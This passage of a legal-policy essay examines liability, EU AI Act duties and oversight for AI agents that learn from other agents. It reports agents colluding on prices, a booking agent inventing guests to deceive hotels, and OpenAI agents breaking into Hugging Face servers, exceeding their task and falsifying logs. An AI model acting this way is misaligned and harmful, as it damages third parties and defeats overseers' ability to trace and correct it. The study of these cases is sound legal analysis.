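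Agents can also form something close to an ordinary cartel. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited its competitors into a common pricing scheme. If two managers had exchanged those messages, a court could easily have found an agreement. With agents, the court would have to decide whether they can agree on behalf of companies that knew nothing about the scheme. Contract law already lets software make binding agreements, so it would be odd if a company could enforce the contracts its agent made but disown a cartel the agent joined. It would be harder to justify sending the company's managers to prison.

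The EU's highest court considered a similar problem in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system, whose administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in unlawful coordination unless they distanced themselves from it. But courts could not presume that an agency knew of the message merely because the administrator had sent it. If a software agent on the booking board reads a post proposing a minimum price, its owner can say that no person ever saw the post.

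### Recent pricing laws and the RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused it of feeding private data from competing landlords into those recommendations. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents and to train its models only on private data at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that held prices up and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The settlement binds only RealPage and does not address programs that learn from public prices.

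California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Using or distributing one is illegal as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. The law also helps claimants get past the first stage of a lawsuit, because their complaints no longer have to rule out the possibility that the businesses acted independently. If two hotels run separate agents that learn to keep prices high by watching each other's websites, there is still no agreement or coercion. Two hotels that rent the same language model might be using a common algorithm, but that alone would not be illegal either.

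A New York law in force since December 2025 goes further but covers only rented homes. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly, or with reckless disregard, set rents on the advice of software that combines data from two or more owners. This largely removes the need to prove that landlords agreed with one another. The wording does not distinguish private data from public data, so the law may cover even a landlord's own software agent that collects advertised rents.

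A broader rule could forbid any program that keeps prices above the competitive level, but a firm can seldom know what that level is and would have to worry whenever its agent did not cut a price. A more practical rule would regulate what the programs do, for example by prohibiting those that punish a rival's price cut. Regulators could test for this by forcing a price cut and watching the response, much as Calvano and colleagues did.

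### A threat nobody wrote

In February 2015 police in Amsterdam visited the programmer Jeffry van der Goot about a death threat on Twitter. The threat came from a bot that made new sentences out of pieces of his old posts. The bot was exchanging messages with another bot when it produced a sentence that mentioned an event in the city and wanting to kill people. According to van der Goot, the police told him he was responsible because the bot posted in his name and used his words. He deleted the bot at their request, and nobody charged him.

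The police were right to ask, since people at the event could not have known that no one meant the threat. But a conviction would have been difficult. Dutch law treats knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result as intent, a standard close to recklessness. Van der Goot had no reason to expect a threat from posts that contained none. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning the speaker knew others could take the words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway.

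The bot did not learn socially, as defined here, because it got its original behaviour from its owner's posts. The owner of a bot that learned from strangers' posts would have an even better defence, at least until the bot first posted something threatening. An owner who kept it running after that would be much closer to recklessness.

Defamation law has a similar gap. In the United States, public figures who sue over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A language model has no knowledge in the legal sense, and its developer has usually never seen the statement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice.

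Australian courts have been more willing to interpret intent broadly. Loh discusses *Trkulja v Google*, in which lower courts took the view that Google intended to publish whatever its automated systems produced, because its employees had built those systems and let them run. Loh objects that this is in effect strict liability. The objection is fair, because if starting a program meant intending everything it later did, requiring intent would add nothing.

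### Fraud and the false bookings

In England, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement, knowing that it is or might be untrue, and intending to gain by it or to cause a loss. The statement counts even if only a computer receives it. The travel firm gained from the false bookings, but nobody at the firm knew they were false.

The family might prefer a civil claim for deceit, because deceit covers purely financial loss, which negligence often does not. Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), a false statement is fraudulent only if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The firm's staff had no opinion about any particular guest, because they never looked at the names. The software agent's note recorded that the names were invented, and agency law might treat that as the firm's knowledge. But English courts have refused to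 find fraud by combining what two innocent people knew. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the seller of a bungalow knew of its defects but not what his estate agent had told the buyer, while the estate agent did not know of the defects. The seller was not liable for fraud. A judge who reasoned in the same way would be very unlikely to find fraud by combining the innocent staff's state of mind with the software's record.

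The answer changes if a manager reads the note in mid-July and lets the agent carry on, because the firm is then knowingly deceiving hotels. The family could claim for the room-nights lost after that date. A manager who guesses what the note contains and avoids opening it is not much safer, because many courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A manager who never thinks about the notes has a defence to fraud.

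Someone who posted the tip to make other firms' agents deceive hotels could be guilty even if everyone at the travel firm was innocent. Criminal law has long treated a person who uses an unwitting helper, such as a child sent to steal, as the one who committed the crime. In practice, it would be very hard to prove that a person wrote the tip and that they intended the deception.

### Judging people by objective standards

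In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs lack intentions and that the law should stop looking for them. They make two proposals based on existing legal tools. First, the law would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, much as tort law presumes that people intend results they know to be practically certain. Second, where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, the test would be whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably, and the program itself would have no legal duties.

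In their view, the law sometimes makes liability depend on what a defendant was actually thinking, mainly to protect human freedom and to avoid deterring people from lawful conduct. A newspaper that had to pay for every honest mistake about a politician would print less about politicians. A program has no freedom to protect and does not fear lawsuits, so they conclude that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

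Applied to defamation, this would make the designers of a language model liable if they were careless in choosing its training data, testing it or filtering its output. A public figure would no longer have to prove malice. In the hotel example, the family would only have to show that the travel firm had not taken reasonable care to stop its agent deceiving hotels. This would help a great deal if the claim also covered financial loss, as deceit does, but the essay does not discuss whether it would.

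The two proposals can lead to different results when a firm has taken every reasonable precaution. A reasonableness test would clear the firm. But if the law presumed that the agent intended to deceive and attributed that intention to the firm, as it would with a lying clerk, the firm would have to pay. Ayres and Balkin's own principle seems to favour the second result, because a careful employer is still vicariously liable for a clerk's lies, whereas under the reasonableness test a careful firm would avoid liability by using software instead of a clerk.

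Social learning also makes "foreseeable" harder to apply, because courts would argue about how to describe the harm, as they do in negligence cases.

The biggest problem arises in criminal law, which Ayres and Balkin list among the areas that depend on intent but do not include among their applications. Sending a manager to prison for fraud because she did not check a file treats carelessness as lying. Legislatures do punish some negligence, mostly when people die, but they define and name those crimes as carelessness. Loh proposes an offence in Singapore of negligently using a bot to stir up hatred between religious or racial groups, punishable by up to three years in prison. Intent is hard to give up even in this draft, which still requires an act that the defendant "knows is prejudicial". A companion draft on false statements would punish a person who negligently makes a bot "with the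 intention of" communicating a falsehood.

Over-deterrence is a concern in civil cases as well, because the threat of liability can discourage people from releasing programs. Loh worries that heavy duties would leave the market to a few large companies. A hobbyist like van der Goot would probably not have built his bot if he had needed a lawyer's advice first. The problem is smaller under a reasonable care standard than under strict liability, because people can protect themselves by being careful, but it remains while nobody knows what reasonable care requires.

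*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes keeping the intent requirement and adapting it to software. Courts would use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. The proposal draws on evidence that agents can form strategies and pursue goals persistently. It would fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which wrote that they were going beyond their task but carried on. A court would still have to attribute the intention to somebody, and punishing people for it would raise the same objection as before.

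### Recklessness and corporate guilt

For the worst cases, existing criminal law may need less change than it seems to. Recklessness requires a guilty mind, but awareness of the risk is enough. In 2014 two artists programmed a bot to buy random items from an illegal online market, and it bought ecstasy. According to Loh, the Swiss police seized the bot and its purchases but cleared the artists, possibly because of artistic freedom. Nobody had told the bot to buy drugs, but anyone who has a bot buy at random from a market full of drugs knows it may buy some, so a law against recklessly obtaining drugs could have covered the case.

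Companies are also easier to convict than individuals in some places. Some American courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, so a company can be treated as knowing something that no single employee knew. At OpenAI, some staff knew of the first message board and others knew that someone had taken over an internal service. Together they might have known that the company's tests were not secure. That would be good evidence of recklessness, but would not show that the company intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

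Australia's Criminal Code can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove the authorisation or permission by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. These provisions could apply to a company that kept rewarding results while its agents broke into other people's systems, but they are less suited to a first incident that nobody expected.

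The Australian government is considering a new offence. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, prepared by the prime minister's department, calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". According to Bot Mutiny, the review recommends exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model, if the model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

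Britain has had a similar offence for fraud since September 2025, which makes large organisations liable if they lack reasonable procedures to prevent it. However, the offence applies only if a person connected with the organisation commits the fraud, and software is not a person. Under the Australian proposal, the model's harmful conduct would take the place of a person's crime. The company would be punished for its own carelessness, so a court would not have to treat it as having intended the break-in.

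As described, the offence would apply to companies that develop models, so it would probably not cover a travel firm that rents one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines would deter the richest developers and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Such liability would be easier to defend if prosecutors had to prove that an executive had ignored a warning about the agents.

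## Duties to keep agents under oversight before harm occurs

Liability rules take effect after someone has suffered harm. A regulation can require precautions in advance, and an authority can fine a firm that omits them even if no harm follows, just as the police can fine a speeding driver who hits nobody. Such fines do not compensate victims. In the hotel example, the travel firm would pay the fine to the state, and the family would still need to bring its own claim.

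The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has the most detailed rules of this kind. It divides duties mainly between a system's deployer and its provider, which develops the system and either sells or uses it under its own name. The travel firm is both. Most of the duties that matter for learning apply only to "high-risk" systems. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

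### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, so an agent is high-risk under the same conditions as any other AI system. It is high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of a regulated product, such as a lift, or if its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring and policing.

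According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and the provider's intended purpose decides whether a system is on it. Booking hotel rooms is not a listed use, so the booking agent is not high-risk. Its memory and its access to strangers' advice made it dangerous to the family, but they do not affect its classification.

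A general assistant that also books hotels might be high-risk, because under the draft guidelines a company that presents an agent as useful for nearly everything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses too. The draft treats linked agents as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company could not escape the rules by splitting a hiring decision among five agents. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

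Some lighter rules apply to the booking agent. Since 2 August 2026, customers who deal with it directly must be able to tell that it is an AI. This rule would not have helped the family, who received only reservations. The Act also bans some harmful manipulation. Applying that ban to the false bookings would be a stretch, although they deceived the family into turning guests away.

A developer that supplies a general-purpose model has separate duties. For the most powerful models, these include assessing and reducing large-scale risks. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it belongs in this group.

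Data protection law applies as well, because the agent handles customers' personal details. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe guidance from Spain's data protection authority that comes close to the problem of social learning. Firms should keep an agent's memory separate for different users and purposes, and delete it after a set period. The authority also recommends a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of the following:

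- reading material from untrusted sources
- access to sensitive data
- taking actions that affect people

The booking agent probably does all three, so under this guidance a person should have been watching it. The guidance protects the customers' data rather than the hotel's income, but someone checking the memory for personal data might have found the note about invented guests.

### Duties for high-risk agents that keep learning

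Suppose the travel firm also uses an agent to screen job applications, which is a high-risk use. The agent reads on a message board for recruitment agents that people with gaps in their employment rarely stay long, and it starts rejecting applicants with such gaps.

The Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The oversight must match the agent's risks and autonomy.

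The robustness rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* deals with learning directly. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors arising from its contact with people or other systems. If it keeps learning, its provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a biased output influences later input. The screening agent would be in such a loop if it rejected everyone with a gap, noted that none of the firm's successful recruits had one, and took this to confirm the tip. The booking agent's note worked similarly, because each successful booking was a reason to repeat the method. But it is doubtful whether a profitable trick counts as a "biased" output.

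High-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial changes. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not expressly require a record of every text an agent reads, so the screening agent's log might contain the rejections but not the tip.

Before release, the provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a hiring system, the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, such as an unforeseen change that affects compliance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) explains that changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

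The travel firm could therefore plan for its screening agent to learn which interview times suit its managers, but hardly for it to learn whatever other agents recommend, because nobody can assess that in advance. If the agent began rejecting people with employment gaps, that would probably be a substantial modification, but the firm might not know it had happened. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act.

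*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* proposes a technical solution for agents in the credit business. An agent may change only the software around its model, and every change must pass an automatic gate that logs the change before it takes effect. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering is detectable. This would make changes much easier to trace, but the design does not monitor bias. The gate might therefore record the screening agent's new rule without detecting what was wrong with it.

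After release, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system's operation. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer must inform the provider and suspend its use. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure that the data suit the system's purpose. This duty could matter if the deployer lets a purchased agent read a public board.

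None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for the listed uses, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Agents already in use when the duties start will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and it is unclear whether a year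 of saved notes would count as such a change.

### Assessment before the agent meets other agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act was designed for a different kind of technology. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that people can divide responsibility for it among clearly defined roles. These assumptions are more likely to fail when an agent adapts and acts by itself.

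Their opening example shows that testing an agent in one place may reveal little about how it will behave in another. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. At first Claude lost money and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Results there improved substantially with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system was then used at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A provider that had assessed the agent only among Anthropic's staff would have been too optimistic about how it would behave among journalists.

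The criticism is partly unfair, because the Act requires resilience to other systems and monitoring after release. It is more convincing about what providers can do in practice, because they have to identify likely problems before release, while what an agent learns depends on people and agents it has not yet encountered. The Act also gives duties to the provider and deployer of each system separately, so its high-risk rules do not require the firms whose agents posted the booking tip to check what their agents teach other firms' agents.

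In its answer on agents, the Commission describes its regulatory thinking as "only preliminary" and says that the EU's AI Office is watching developments and may consider new strategies. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. The draft rule on linked agents is a useful start, but it concerns agents that serve a common high-risk purpose, and the booking agent and the strangers' agents on the board had no such purpose.

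### Voluntary commitments in Singapore and the United States

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, decide when a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and inform and train its users.

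This advice suits the booking agent better than the EU's high-risk rules do, because it does not depend on a list of uses. A firm that allowed its agent to use only approved services would have had to decide whether to approve the board. But the framework is voluntary, so the travel firm would not be fined for ignoring it.

The main federal commitments in the United States are voluntary too. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board supervision.

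On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

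Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

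An outside auditor could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack. With access to incident records, an auditor might have told the leaders who handled the July outage about the May sighting of the first message board. The accord would do little about the booking agent, because the travel firm has not signed it and an auditor at the model's developer would not see the firm's notes.

Three proposals in Congress would create binding duties for developers of the most advanced models. Transformer reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their methods of oversight differ:

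- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing the problem. As of early December, none of the three measures is law.

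| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | None, because hotel booking is not a listed use |
| EU transparency rules | Binding since August 2026 | Customers must be able to tell that it is an AI |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Only the model's developer has duties |
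| EU data protection law | Binding | The travel firm must protect customers' data |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | It would recommend limits and human approval |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None for the travel firm |
| Federal bills in the United States | Proposals | None for the travel firm |

### Identity and records across organisations

A firm can supervise its own agent but not the agents that its agent interacts with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, examines how this limits the available precautions. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, each depends partly on the others and on how well the platform enforces its rules. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents,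 and protection depends mostly on public infrastructure and collective action.

The booking board could be a shared platform or an open environment. If its operator admitted only known firms and removed tips that broke hotels' rules, the travel firm would have some protection. If anyone could post, the firm could only restrict its own agent.

Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things that are missing. Srinivasan reports that the US standards agency NIST began work on such standards in February 2026 and has described how existing identity systems could be adapted to agents. The open-source project OpenTelemetry has published common formats for recording an agent's actions and tool use, but no law yet requires companies to use them.

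*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that today's protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. The paper proposes an agent registry to link agents to those responsible for them, but the registry relies on a system that the paper's authors designed.

If each agent had a reliable identity, the family might not need to sue. If every booking showed which firm's agent had made it, the hotel could limit the number of rooms per firm, and an agent could no longer get round the limit by inventing guests. This would work only if booking platforms checked the identity and refused agents without one. An agent could still avoid the check by filling in an ordinary web form as if it were a person.

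A log that traces what the agent learned would have to show what it read and which notes it reread before each booking. The agent must not be able to edit this log, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries during the July attack. The log would also contain customers' travel plans and personal details, which the firm would have to protect and eventually delete.

Identification and basic logs seem worth requiring for agents that buy or book from strangers. Registering every agent is harder to justify, because a program that sorts its owner's holiday photos poses little risk to anyone else.

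### Human review at machine speed

People cannot approve every step when agents act quickly. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents posted about eight to ten messages or files a minute, day and night. But the attack took days to develop, and a person who knew about it could have stopped it. Speed is a greater obstacle to oversight when an agent can send money or delete files within seconds.

Reviewing slower work can also fail. A clerk who spent two minutes on each of the travel firm's 20,000 bookings would need 667 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work, and might still miss the trick because each booking looked normal by itself.

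Evidence from other fields suggests that people are often poor at correcting machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the scan, whereas someone approving an agent's hotel booking would have less information to check it against.

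Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about public administration in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people are largely unable to perform the oversight such policies require. He also warned that a human reviewer can make a faulty system seem safe and take the blame for its mistakes.

Neither study tested people who supervise agents. Anthropic's figures on its programming agent are more relevant, but they do not show whether the experienced users, who interrupted it more often, did so at the right moments.

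One alternative is to ask a person only about unusual actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that this works only with a well-chosen rule for when to ask. A rule that flagged stays costing more than 500 euros would probably have missed the invented guests. Comparing guests' names with those of the firm's customers would have caught them at once, but only if someone had thought to include that check before anything went wrong.

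*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight which only reacts to an agent's behaviour is not enough. It proposes a repeating process in which people set limits, monitor the agent as it runs and inspect what it has done. The proposal is philosophical and has not been tested in practice, but it suits social learning well. Limits can block known dangers, and regular inspection of agents' notes may reveal new ones. Another AI could read far more of the notes than a person, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may accept the same bad advice.

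### Using a breach in a claim for damages

A company's breach of a safety rule can make it easier for an injured person to win compensation, for instance through the presumption of defect in the EU's new product liability rules. Nannini and colleagues consider a breach of the AI Act's rule on accuracy and robustness strong evidence of a defect. Claimants cannot yet use the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in this way because those duties do not apply yet.

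Breaches also matter in negligence claims. Interface lists legal requirements among the factors courts consider when deciding what care was reasonable. In many American states, breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness if the law was meant to protect people like the injured person from the kind of harm they suffered. German law similarly allows claims for breach of a protective law, including for purely financial loss if the law was meant to protect people's finances.

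Even if the booking agent were high-risk, the hotel would struggle to meet that condition. The AI Act is mainly meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a court might decide that a small hotel's income falls outside its purpose. A rejected job applicant would have a better argument, because protection from discrimination is one of the Act's aims. Either claimant would still have to prove that the breach caused the loss, unless a presumption of causation applied.

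Voluntary standards can also influence a court. If most careful firms followed Singapore's advice, the family could cite it as evidence of what the travel firm should have done. But a firm that follows common practice can still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though few owners supplied them at the time.

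A company's public statements about safety may also expose it to liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading public statements about safety. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. If the case succeeds, a company that announces outside audits under the White House Accord and then fails to arrange them could face a similar claim, even though the accord is not binding.

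The records a regulation requires may be its most valuable result for many claimants. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short for harm that takes time to discover. If the booking agent had been subject to that rule and had read the tip in April, the firm could have deleted the log in October. A family that began investigating its losses after the season might then find no record of where the trick came from.
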